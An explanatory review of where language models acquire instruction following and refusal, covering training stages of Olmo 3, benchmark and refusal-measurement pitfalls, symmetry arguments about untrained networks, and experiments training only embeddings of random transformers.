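# Where language models get instruction following and refusal: evidence from untrained networks and from each stage of training

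## How a language model is built, and how its behaviour is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. It starts as a collection of random numbers. Its developers then train it in stages, first on a very large body of general text and then on examples and feedback that turn it into an assistant. The finished assistant follows instructions, answering a request where a plain text predictor might just continue it, and it refuses some requests as unsafe. Researchers disagree about where in this sequence the two behaviours come from. One view is that an untrained network has no language or behaviour, so training must supply everything. Another is that the random network already contains useful mechanisms, which training finds and uses. A third view, whose best-known form is the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that the long first stage teaches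 the abilities and later training only brings them out. A fourth is that the later stages add new behaviour. The answer may differ between instruction following and refusal, and it depends heavily on what each stage contains and how researchers measure the result.

### Tokens, weights and the training loss

A language model processes text as tokens, short strings such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Developers usually build this list with byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single bytes, finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the list, and repeats until the list reaches a chosen size. Frequent English words end up as single tokens, while an unusual surname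 takes several. The vocabulary therefore reflects some statistics of human text before anyone trains the network.

Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient case because the institute published its data, code and intermediate versions. It uses the tokeniser of the previous Olmo version, which derives from OpenAI's cl100k, a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Even an Olmo 3 network with random weights therefore has a vocabulary that reflects the text OpenAI used to build cl100k.

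The network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and its weights are the numbers in those operations that training adjusts. Before training, software draws the weights at random, typically from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation near 0.02, so about 95% of them lie between −0.04 and 0.04. A network that still has these values is an untrained model. Trained or not, the network takes the tokens so far and outputs, for each token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

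Training requires a number for how far off the probabilities are. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that number is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If each word in "The cat sat" is one token, a model might give probability 0.10 to "The" at the start, 0.02 to "cat" after "The", and 0.25 to "sat" after "The cat". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 3.91 and 1.39, and their average, 2.53, is the loss. A model that gave every correct token probability 1 would have a loss of 0. One that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 100,000, or about 11.5, and untrained networks start near that value. After each batch of text, the training algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The text doesn't need to be labelled, because the correct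 answer at each position is the token that comes next.

### The stages of training

Pretraining applies this loss to a very large body of text. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% were web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% program code and the rest other material. Ettinger and colleagues saved question-and-answer pairs and chat examples for later, partly because such data has an outsized effect on test scores. But they ranked web pages with a quality classifier whose examples of good text included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations. They then discarded the bottom 40% and repeated the best pages up to seven times, so pages that resemble an assistant's answers probably had a better chance of being included.

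Midtraining keeps the next-token loss of pretraining but changes the data. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe it as a bridge between pretraining and post-training, and complain that developers use the word for different things, from adding long documents to lowering the learning rate. In Olmo 3, midtraining covers 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining amount. About 6% of those tokens are instruction data, meaning requests with answers, and roughly another 8% are worked reasoning. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which a smaller share of instruction data, about 1% of the midtraining samples, markedly reduced the fine-tuning a model needed afterwards.

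A short stage of training on long documents completes the base model, which is the model before any post-training. Despite its name, the Olmo 3 base model was trained on more than raw text. Part of its midtraining data comes from Tülu 3, an earlier set of assistant examples whose safety prompts Ettinger and colleagues reuse in later training. The base model's training data therefore includes a great many answered requests, and quite possibly some refusals.

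Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example requests paired with the desired responses. The loss is again cross-entropy, usually computed only over the response tokens. The SFT dataset for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers directly, has about 2.15 million examples. About 110,000 of them (5%) come from safety datasets.

Developers also introduce the chat template at this stage. It is a fixed format that wraps each turn of a conversation in special tokens, so that the model can tell the user's words from its own. Ettinger and colleagues tried introducing these tokens earlier, in midtraining. The resulting models kept printing them in their answers, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. With the same template in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The models could still do most of the arithmetic,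 but the stray tokens had broken the program that extracts the answers. The team therefore held the special tokens back until SFT. A change of format can look like the loss of an ability, and a format change that raises a model's score after fine-tuning can just as easily look like a new ability.

Preference tuning works on pairs of responses to the same request. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the usual method, the loss for a request $x$ with preferred response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$ is

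$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. For many of the Olmo 3 pairs, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model generated the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model generated the rejected one. The contrast between the two responses matters more than the preferred response itself. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a development model on the preferred responses alone, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs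 raised it to 72.9.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from scores on its own responses instead of imitating written answers. It produces several responses to a prompt, a scorer gives each a reward, and training raises the probability of those that beat the group's average. The Olmo 3 scorers compare mathematical answers with a reference, run code against tests, check instructions with a program, and use another language model to grade open-ended chat. Suppose two of four responses earn a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0. The average is 0.5, so the first two count as +0.5 and the others as −0.5. If all four earn 0, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is why the Olmo 3 team discards such groups. This kind of RL can directly strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally. The roughly 172,000 RL prompts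 for Olmo 3 Instruct cover precise instructions, mathematics, code and general chat. They have no separate safety category, although safety makes up about a tenth of the DPO pairs.

Besides Instruct, there is a Think branch, whose models write out their reasoning before they answer. Instruct SFT starts from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, so an Instruct model "after SFT" has been through two rounds of SFT. Another set of models, called RL-Zero, are trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

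### Checkpoints and open model families

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Researchers can run the same test on a series of checkpoints to see when a score changes. Developers usually release only the final version of an *open-weight* model, sometimes without even its base model. For example, Qwen 3 32B, which Ettinger and colleagues use as a comparison, has no public base model.

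Three model families offer more. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, consists of base models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Each model has 154 checkpoints, the first of which holds the random starting weights. Pythia is useful for studying pretraining but has no official assistant version. The OLMo family covers every stage up to RL. SmolLM, from the company Hugging Face, is a family of small models whose third generation went through SFT and preference tuning but not RL.

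*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) measured how often probes erred on a truth task at successive Olmo 3 checkpoints. Probes are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. For the 7-billion-weight model, the error rate was 0.286 after 10,000 training steps (about 42 billion tokens, less than 1% of pretraining), 0.151 at the end of pretraining and 0.105 at the end of midtraining. A probe detects information inside the network, but that information may never affect what the model writes.

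### Measuring instruction following

IFEval, a widely used benchmark, consists of about 500 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. No human or model has to judge the responses, but the score doesn't measure their quality. A rambling or nonsensical answer passes if it meets the constraints.

A model can also score high on a test because it was trained on the kinds of constraint the test uses. The RL prompts for Olmo 3 include constraint types from IFEval. The final 7-billion-weight Instruct model scores about 86 on IFEval but about 32 on IFBench, a similar test with constraints that were not in the training. Some of that gap may exist because IFBench's constraints are harder, but an IFEval score alone is weak evidence that a model can follow instructions in general.

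AlpacaEval comes closer to measuring ordinary usefulness. A language model compares two responses to the same prompt, one from the model under test and one from a fixed reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. These judge models tend to favour longer answers, so the commonly used version corrects for length statistically. A base model that can produce the right answer but keeps writing more questions will lose most comparisons, so a low win rate doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or only the right format.

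IFEval and AlpacaEval scores can move in opposite directions. When Ettinger and colleagues ran RL on IFEval-style prompts alone, higher IFEval scores went with lower AlpacaEval scores. Training on a mixture that included chat scored by a judge kept both high. Small differences on either test mean little because scores vary between runs. Across 14 models with three runs each, the average standard deviation between runs was 0.9 points for IFEval and 1.2 for AlpacaEval.

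### Measuring refusal

The easiest way to count refusals is to search for stock phrases. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) does this for one of its two safety measures. It counts a response as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and every other response to a harmful request adds to the *attack success rate*. This method misses refusals that use unusual wording. It also counts a response as a refusal if it opens with an apology and then gives the dangerous instructions.

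The alternative is a judge, usually another language model, that reads the request and the response. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) defines the unsafe rate as the share of responses that give substantive help with a harmful request. It uses two public collections of such requests, AILuminate (1,200 prompts) and SORRY-Bench (440 prompts).

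The result depends heavily on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 3.4% of GPT-5.5's SORRY-Bench responses unsafe, while the benchmark's own judge labelled 17.0% unsafe. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a far smaller model, the figures were 5.7% and 13.1%, so changing the judge reverses which model looks safer. Comparisons between training stages can also be confounded by prompt format. Latif and colleagues gave the Olmo 3 base model its requests as plain text to complete, but used a chat template for the later versions. They had little choice, because the base model had never trained on the template's special tokens. Any difference between the base model and the later versions therefore combines the effects of training and format.

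Safety measures are least reliable for models that cannot answer at all. The judge in this study is instructed to count a response as safe if it refuses, deflects, warns or simply contains no substantive harmful content. An untrained network that prints random tokens would therefore have an unsafe rate of about zero, lower than any commercial assistant in the study, even though it never refused anything. Phrase matching makes the opposite error and counts the same output as compliance, because random tokens almost never include "I cannot".

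| Response to a harmful request | Phrase matching | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A plain refusal | Refusal | Safe |
| Working instructions | Successful attack | Unsafe |
| An apology, then working instructions | Refusal | Unsafe |
| Random tokens | Successful attack | Safe |
| More questions in the style of the request | Successful attack | Safe |

The last row is typical of base models, which often extend a question instead of answering it. The Olmo 3 base model had an unsafe rate of 39.0% on SORRY-Bench, and the remaining 61.0% includes both real refusals and harmless or incoherent continuations. Safe rates are also hard to interpret for strong models, though for other reasons. In GPT-5.5's AILuminate results, 17.6% had no text to judge, because the model had returned nothing or the provider had blocked the request, but were still counted as safe.

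Latif and colleagues recommend publishing the unsafe rate alongside the share of prompts that received an answer, because a missing answer is not a successful refusal. This share accounts for missing answers but not for nonsensical ones. To tell whether a model at an early stage refuses, a researcher needs at least three labels for its responses (declines, helps, does neither) and must check that the same model can answer harmless requests of similar difficulty.

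## The view that an untrained network has no language and no behaviour

The simplest of the four views is that training must supply all language and behaviour, and much of it follows from a short proof. The procedure that sets the starting weights doesn't use any text, so it treats all vocabulary entries alike. An untrained network therefore can't apologise, because "sorry" is interchangeable with "table". But the proof is about averages over many random networks, and a single random network can treat entries quite differently.

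### The argument from symmetry

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient size for the arithmetic. As the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy explains in his lecture *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)*, its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and the model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. A series of layers turns the embeddings of the text so far into a final list of 768 numbers, $h$. The network then compares $h$ with an output vector $u_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

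$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{h \cdot u_v}}{\sum_w e^{h \cdot u_w}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, and $h \cdot u_v$ is the token's score, the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose that the output vectors are separate from the input embeddings. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Software draws every output vector from the same distribution, independently of the other output vectors and of the rest of the network.
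2. Take any network that this procedure could produce, and swap the output vectors of "sorry" and "table". The altered network was exactly as likely to come up as the original.
3. The swap doesn't affect $h$, which depends only on the input embeddings and the layers. It therefore exchanges the probabilities of the two words and leaves all other probabilities as they were.
4. Averaged over all possible networks, "sorry" and "table" must therefore have the same probability after any text. This holds for every pair of tokens, and the $V$ probabilities in a vocabulary of size $V$ add up to 1, so each averages $1/V$.

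In practice, a number called the random seed fixes all the random draws, so an average over networks is an average over seeds.

The average loss needs one more step, because the loss uses logarithms. Suppose two random networks give the correct token probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. The average probability is 0.2, and −ln 0.2 is 1.61. But the two losses are 2.30 and 1.20, which average 1.75. By Jensen's inequality, averaging the losses never gives less than the loss of the average:

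$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln p(v \mid x)] \;\ge\; -\ln \mathbb{E}[p(v \mid x)] = \ln V$$

For GPT-2's vocabulary, ln 50,257 is about 10.8 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). No untrained network of this kind can have a lower loss, averaged over seeds, on any text, whether English, Python or shuffled letters.

The expected loss is slightly above the bound. A normalisation step just before the output gives the entries of $h$ an average square of 1. If the output weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, each score has a variance of 768 × 0.02², or about 0.31. Normally distributed scores add half their variance to the expected loss, which brings it to about 10.98. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, as in many larger models, the same calculation adds 0.82.

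Programmers use this result to catch mistakes. Karpathy's rule, quoted in the blog post *bias initialization* (2023), is to verify that a classifier with $n$ classes starts with a loss of −ln(1/n). A language model is a classifier with one class per token, so its loss should start near ln V. If it starts far above that, the initial weights are probably too large, and the network is making confident, wrong predictions.

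### Shared embeddings

Many models use one matrix for both purposes, so $u_v$ is the embedding of $v$. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) lists GPT-2, BERT and Gemma as examples. Sharing saves the largest fraction of weights in small models. Embedding matrices make up 73.4% of the weights in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model but only about 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Models with many billions of weights more often keep the two matrices separate. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 share them, while DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 don't.

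With sharing, the third step of the argument fails, because swapping the vectors of "sorry" and "table" now changes $h$ if "sorry" is in the text. The swap still does not change $h$ when neither word is in the text, so all absent tokens have the same average probability, but tokens already in the text can have more.

How much more likely the network is to repeat the last token depends on the layers. They add their output to the last token's embedding instead of replacing it, so some of that embedding remains in $h$ and raises the token's own score. With GPT-2's dimensions, if $h$ were only the rescaled embedding, the score would be about 15 and the network would repeat the last token with a probability of about 99%. In practice, the layers also add a large random component to $h$. If the embedding accounts for a tenth of the length of $h$, the score falls to about 1.5, which still makes the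 last token nearly five times as probable as it would otherwise be.

Consistent with this, an informal comparison in the blog post *GPT-2 implementation* found that the untrained model repeated the same token when the embeddings were shared and printed gibberish when they were separate. Sharing the embeddings also removes the guarantee about the loss, since a text that repeats one token a thousand times can have a loss below ln V. Ordinary text seldom repeats a token immediately, so sharing probably has little effect on its loss.

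### Why such a network neither obeys nor refuses

In GPT-2's vocabulary, the refusal "I can't do that" takes five different tokens. The probability that a response from an untrained network with separate embeddings begins with these five tokens is close to (1/50,257)⁵, or about 3 in 10²⁴. A program that had generated a million responses every second since the Big Bang would by now have printed it about once. There are many ways to refuse, but even a million different five-token refusals would together have a chance of only about 3 in 10¹⁸. "Sure, here are the", which also takes five different tokens, is exactly as likely as the refusal. (The multiplication is slightly inexact, because one network produces all five probabilities. It matters mainly for strings that repeat a token.)

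A behaviour can be rare, so low odds alone don't show that an untrained network lacks it. To refuse, in the sense that matters for safety, a model must decline harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Averaged over untrained networks, the probability of "sorry" is 1/V after both a request for bomb-making instructions and a request for a cake recipe. The two probabilities differ slightly in any single network, because different requests produce different values of $h$. But a network in which the bomb request raises the probability of "sorry" is as likely as one in which it raises the probability of "table" by the same amount, so the difference has nothing to do with the request being harmful.

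Instruction following fails for the same reason. On average, a request to answer in French doesn't make French words more likely. The one exception is copying. If the network uses the same embeddings for input and output, a request that contains "sorry" can make "sorry" more likely in the output, whatever the request is about.

### What a single random network does

In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) say the prevailing assumption is that untrained models are blank slates, and they argue against it. They fed 2,000 sequences of random tokens into an untrained network built like GPT-2 and recorded which token scored highest after each sequence. The token that most often scored highest did so 58.5 times as often as the most frequent token appeared in a uniform random draw.

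In a larger test they used 10,000 sequences per network and varied the seed. They kept the embeddings fixed and redrew only the layers, so that the token numbers are comparable between seeds. The results for sequences of 1,024 tokens were:

| Untrained network | Seed | Most frequent top token | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 type | 42 | No. 666 | 5.20% |
| Small GPT-2 type | 43 | No. 7328 | 6.75% |
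| Small LLaMA-2 type | 42 | No. 11048 | 0.07% |
| Small LLaMA-2 type | 43 | No. 21436 | 0.07% |
| GPT-2 type, 1.2 billion weights | 42 | No. 23062 | 6.35% |
| GPT-2 type, 1.2 billion weights | 43 | No. 20694 | 10.20% |

The effect is almost a hundred times weaker in the LLaMA-2 type, where 0.07% means 7 inputs out of 10,000, although Li and colleagues call it robust across architectures. Even the top token has a low probability, about 0.02% with the spread of scores calculated above for GPT-2's dimensions. The preference would be obvious if a program always picked the highest-scoring token, but sampling from the probabilities would produce something close to uniform noise.

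The preference arises because the layers push unrelated inputs towards the same internal direction. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the final vectors of unrelated inputs. This measure is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. The average was 0.46 in the full network, 0.25 with only the MLPs and almost exactly 0 with only attention.

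MLPs have this effect because their activation functions treat positive and negative numbers differently. The simplest, ReLU, replaces every negative number with 0, so even two unrelated inputs produce lists without negative entries, and such lists always overlap somewhat. Li and colleagues prove that the expected similarity after one simplified MLP of this kind is 1/π, or about 0.32, and that it would stay at 0 with tanh, which treats both signs alike. Attention then amplifies the overlap. With random weights, it averages almost evenly over the positions so far, which cancels what differs between them and keeps what they share. In a simplified network with 128 tokens, one averaging step raised the similarity from 0.31 to 0.98, whereas a second MLP raised it only to 0.49.

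Similarly, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) proved in *Initial Guessing Bias* that an untrained classifier can assign every input to the same class. Whether it does depends on choices such as its activation function, its depth and how the data is prepared.

None of this contradicts the symmetry argument, because the favoured token changes with the seed. Favouring a token doesn't amount to a disposition to refuse either, because a network that happened to favour "sorry" would favour it after both harmful and harmless requests.

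### Searching untrained networks for concepts

The symmetry argument covers a network's output, but the network might contain meaningful structure that never affects it. Researchers who look for concepts inside trained models often run the same search on a random network as a control.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, searched two language models for 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, each represented by a list of 50 tokens. They passed every token through each model on its own and recorded whether each internal number was positive or negative. A concept counted as readable if the sign of at least one of these numbers separated its tokens from the rest of the vocabulary with a score of 0.75 or more, where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect separation. All 175 concepts were readable in the trained Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B,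 but none were when the same models had random weights.

The random version of a third model, Mistral 7B, had 11 readable concepts out of 175. Nalagatla and colleagues attribute this remaining signal to similarities between input embeddings, which they consider stronger in Mistral's smaller vocabulary. Chance alone may explain it. A smaller vocabulary probably contains fewer of the listed words as single tokens, and shorter lists are more likely to match by chance. With a list of 12 words, about 2 of 4,096 random dimensions would have the same sign for all 12. When the team searched for concepts without word lists, the only group they found in the random Mistral was "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding".

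Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, tested for shared structure by training a model on a single sentence and measuring how its predictions changed for other sentences. For example, they might fine-tune it to write the unrelated word "glam" instead of "duck" in "A duck quacks". If the model represents the bird and the verb "to duck" separately, the change should spread mainly to other sentences about the bird. One experiment used 98 words ending in "-er", some naming a person or thing that does something ("teacher") and others comparatives ("taller"). In a trained RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in missing words, changes spread within each group. A measure of how well the spread separates the groups was 0.89 in the trained model and 0.52 in the untrained version, where chance is 0.5.

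In the untrained RoBERTa, changes affected some words more than others, wherever the changes started. To check whether this pattern came from the words or from the random initialisation, Rozner and Shain initialised the model with seven seeds, correlated the patterns of all 21 pairs of networks, and compared the average correlation with 10,000 random shuffles. The average was higher in 72% of the shuffles than in the real data (p = 0.720, and 0.725 with a different way of shuffling). They therefore found no evidence of a pattern common to the seeds, which is what the symmetry argument predicts.

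Other methods do find structure in random networks. Nalagatla and colleagues mention that sparse autoencoders, which fit a large dictionary of features to millions of internal activations, produce clean-looking features even for untrained models. Rozner and Shain raise the same problem with distributed alignment search, a method that trains its own parameters until it finds an effect on the output. A method with many adjustable parameters can create the pattern it is meant to detect, so a positive result on random weights is often a reason to doubt the method.

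### Traces of language and human design

A language model's vocabulary reflects human text even before the network is trained, so an untrained model prints gibberish made of real words and word fragments. In GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, "sorry" with its leading space is a single token, and a network choosing tokens at random would produce it about once in 50,257 attempts. A network choosing bytes at random would produce the same six bytes about once in 2.8 × 10¹⁴ attempts.

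The experiment with "-er" words shows the same influence inside the network. In untrained RoBERTa, changes spread from one word to another only if the two shared a token, such as a final "er". The average effect (in log-odds) between words with a shared token was 2.6 within a group and 3.3 between groups, compared with −0.12 and −0.08 for words without one. The tokeniser had linked "-er" words by spelling, whether they were nouns like "teacher" or comparatives like "taller". In the trained model, the effect of a shared token between the groups was only 0.04, so training had largely removed the tokeniser's link between them.

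People also choose the architecture, which has measurable effects before training. Because attention in a random network averages over the positions so far, the variance of its output at position $i$ is only $1/i$ of the variance at the first position. Li and colleagues use this difference to explain why trained models give the first token a disproportionate share of attention even when it carries no meaning. But the layers operate on lists of numbers, without access to a token's spelling or meaning, so the choice of architecture can't single out the word "sorry". It could still provide general-purpose computations that become useful once the embeddings carry information, which is why some researchers train only the embeddings of a random network.

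### Whether the seed affects the trained model

If starting weights had a lasting influence, two models with the same training could end up behaving differently. Such models hardly differ in their overall skill at prediction. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024), four training runs of a medium-sized GPT-2 on Greek text ended with a loss of 2.802 ± 0.005. Training the same model to predict the text backwards raised the loss to 2.871, a far larger difference than the variation between runs.

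Individual answers vary more. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each for *PolyPythias*, the largest public set of repeated runs. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except for two of the 410-million runs, whose loss spiked during training. Yet models with the same accuracy often chose different answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), settled at about 0.5. Such small models get many questions wrong, and two models can choose different wrong answers to the same question. The seed determined both the starting weights and which texts appeared together in each batch, so the starting weights may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

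*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the effects of starting weights and data order by varying each while keeping the other fixed. It then tests whether classifiers can identify which model wrote a given text. The differences due to randomness were subtle and lay mostly in how often each word appeared, not in how the models put words together.

Li and colleagues tested whether trained networks keep a trace of their random starting weights. They trained networks from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens and fed them random inputs. Each trained network's last internal layer still resembled that of its own starting network more than chance would explain (p < 0.01), and it didn't resemble those of the other seeds to that degree. The correlation was weak, though, and they compared internal numbers, not answers to requests. The closest thing to a social behaviour in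 these studies is the gender bias that van der Wal and colleagues measured. It varied widely between seeds, but they attribute the variation mostly to unreliable tests.

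## The view that an untrained network already holds useful machinery

The symmetry argument implies that an untrained network can't systematically favour English words or decline harmful requests. Its random layers might still do useful calculations once the tokens have suitable embeddings. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that train only the embeddings and leave the layers random.

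### Training only the embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) studied small transformers, the type of network used in GPT-2 and most later language models. They froze the attention and MLP layers at their random starting values and trained only the token embeddings, position embeddings and output vectors, the parts where text enters and leaves the network. They argue that if such a network solves a task, the random layers could already do the central calculation, and training only had to find a suitable code for the inputs and outputs.

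The main networks had two layers and a width of 1,024, meaning that each token's internal vector has 1,024 entries. The layers held 25.2 million frozen weights. For the first of four tasks, training adjusted about 204,000 weights, less than 1% of the total. The tasks were:

- **Modular addition:** add two numbers below 199 and give the remainder after division by 199, so that 150 and 100 give 51. The test used sums that were not in the training data.
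- **Needle in a haystack:** read up to 30 pairs and look one up. After "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b", the answer is 2.
- **Decimal addition:** add two ten-digit numbers digit by digit, starting with the last digit.
- **Parenthesis balancing:** decide whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is correctly matched.

The table gives the median accuracy over ten random starts.

| Task | Embeddings and output trained, width 1,024 | Embeddings and output trained, width 16 | All weights trained, width 16 | Only output trained, width 1,024 |
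|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% | 0.4% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% | 27.3% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 87.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

Guessing would give 0.5% on modular addition. At width 16, the networks with random layers scored barely above that, while full training reached 97.2%. With only the output vectors trained, the wide network got 47.9% of its training sums right but did no better than guessing on new ones, so it had memorised answers. Parenthesis balancing is weak evidence, since every variant scored well on it. Decimal addition is better evidence, because a fully trained LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time, reached only 53.0% on it.

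### How random layers can look something up

Fully trained transformers usually solve the needle task with *induction heads*, which are pairs of attention steps in successive layers. Zhong and Andreas saw a similar pattern in their random layers. In the first layer, each value attends to the marker before it, so the vector for "2" also carries information about "b". In the second layer, the final "b" attends to the value that carries a matching marker and passes "2" to the output.

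A simplified calculation shows how random weights can do the matching. Attention compares a query vector $q$ with another vector $k$ through the score $q^\top M k$, where $M$ is a matrix that is random before training. Let $m_i$ be the embedding of marker $i$. In the experiment, the marker at the end of the sequence has a token of its own, so training can choose its embedding $q_i$ separately. Suppose it chooses $q_i = M m_i$. The score against marker $j$ is then

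$$q_i^\top M m_j = (M m_i)\cdot(M m_j)$$

This score is the squared length of $M m_i$ for the right marker and the dot product of two nearly unrelated vectors for a wrong one. If $M$ is a full square matrix of independent random numbers and the marker embeddings are perpendicular, a wrong score is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the right one at width $d$. That is 3% for 1,024 dimensions and 25% for 16, though 30 markers can't all have perpendicular embeddings in 16 dimensions. The matrix contains no information about markers, and training finds embeddings that suit whichever random matrix was drawn.

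Zhong and Andreas call the general form of this *subspace selection*. The vectors in a network of width 1,024 can vary in 1,024 independent directions, but embedding-only training largely confines them to a few where the frozen layers already compute the desired function. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 72.9% of the variation in the embeddings, against 42.0% after full training. The ten most variable individual entries accounted for only 2.8%, so the calculation was spread across the network rather than concentrated in a few neurons. The number embeddings also formed circles, as they often do in fully trained networks, and addition works on these circles like turning the hand of a clock.

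Working in a small subspace limits what the frozen layers can do. In another experiment, the researchers trained the embeddings of one random network so that its outputs would match those of a second. The matching error rose sharply as the second network's width increased from 12 to 32.

### Facts, stories and depth

To test memory, Zhong and Andreas assigned a random number from 1 to 512 to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers. No rule connects the pairs to the answers, so a network can only memorise them. A network of width 128 reproduced 80.5% of the answers when fully trained and 4.5% when only its embeddings were trained. The fully trained network also stored more per trainable weight, 2.88 bits compared with 0.41, so its larger number of trainable weights doesn't account for the gap.

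*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) used a similar task to measure how much freezing different parts of the network lowers accuracy. Freezing the MLPs reduced accuracy from 100% to 19%, while freezing the query and key weights, which make up the matrix $M$ above, reduced it to 69%. Learning arbitrary facts therefore seems to depend mostly on trained MLPs and partly on trained attention.

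Predicting ordinary text requires both facts and operations. Zhong and Andreas trained only a network's embeddings, with the other layers frozen, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With their vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, an untrained network's loss would be about ln 10,000, or 9.2. Training only the embeddings at width 512 reduced the loss to 2.64, equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens. Training all the weights reduced it to 1.35, equivalent to about 4 tokens. A fully trained network of width 32, with about 0.7 million weights, did roughly as well as the network with frozen layers, which had about 10 million trainable weights.

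The resulting stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense. One continuation about a boy named Max and his tower contains the sentence "Max fell down and hurt his knee", and a little later "Max are very bad and Max." Some of the grammar comes from the trained embeddings and output vectors. They can learn by themselves which tokens tend to follow which, because a token's embedding also reaches the output directly, alongside the layers. But the model needs the attention in its random layers to keep to Max and his tower over several sentences.

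Four random layers did no better than two on the stories. On decimal addition, Dong and colleagues found that embedding-only training achieved 100% with 2 layers, 23.5% with 8 and 22.9% with 16. They attribute this to rank collapse, in which the vectors of different tokens become more alike from layer to layer until the network can hardly distinguish them. The average covariance between token vectors in random networks rose from 0.002 with 2 layers to 0.054 with 32. Li and colleagues measured a related effect, in which random layers push unrelated inputs towards one direction.

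*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compares six random layers with six layers from Gemma 4 31B, a pretrained model, keeping both sets frozen. On copying, where lower scores are better, two random networks scored 0.283 and 0.308, while the pretrained layers scored 0.181. On a task with yes-or-no outputs, the random network's training loss stayed near 0.693 for 50,000 steps, which is the loss from giving each answer a 50% probability. The perfect scores on algorithmic tasks come from wide networks with two layers, whereas large language models usually have dozens of layers.

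### What the architecture contributes

Dong and colleagues also test two more variants, which separate the design of attention from its weights. In the first, the query and key weights are random and frozen while everything else trains. Attention still depends on the input, because the model uses the frozen weights to compare vectors, and training can change those vectors. In the second, a fixed random matrix mixes the positions in the same way for every input, without comparing vectors.

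| Model | Lookup accuracy | Loss on Wikipedia text | Loss on educational web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 100% | 2.78 | 3.05 |
| Random query and key weights | 97.0% | 3.07 | 3.16 |
| Fixed random mixing | 11.2% | 3.73 | 4.08 |

The ability to compare tokens matters far more here than learned weights for comparing them. The architecture is biased towards lookup, regardless of what the tokens mean. Some language tasks don't need this comparison. Fixed mixing classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 92.6% accuracy, slightly above the standard network's 90.6%, probably because individual words reveal most of the sentiment.

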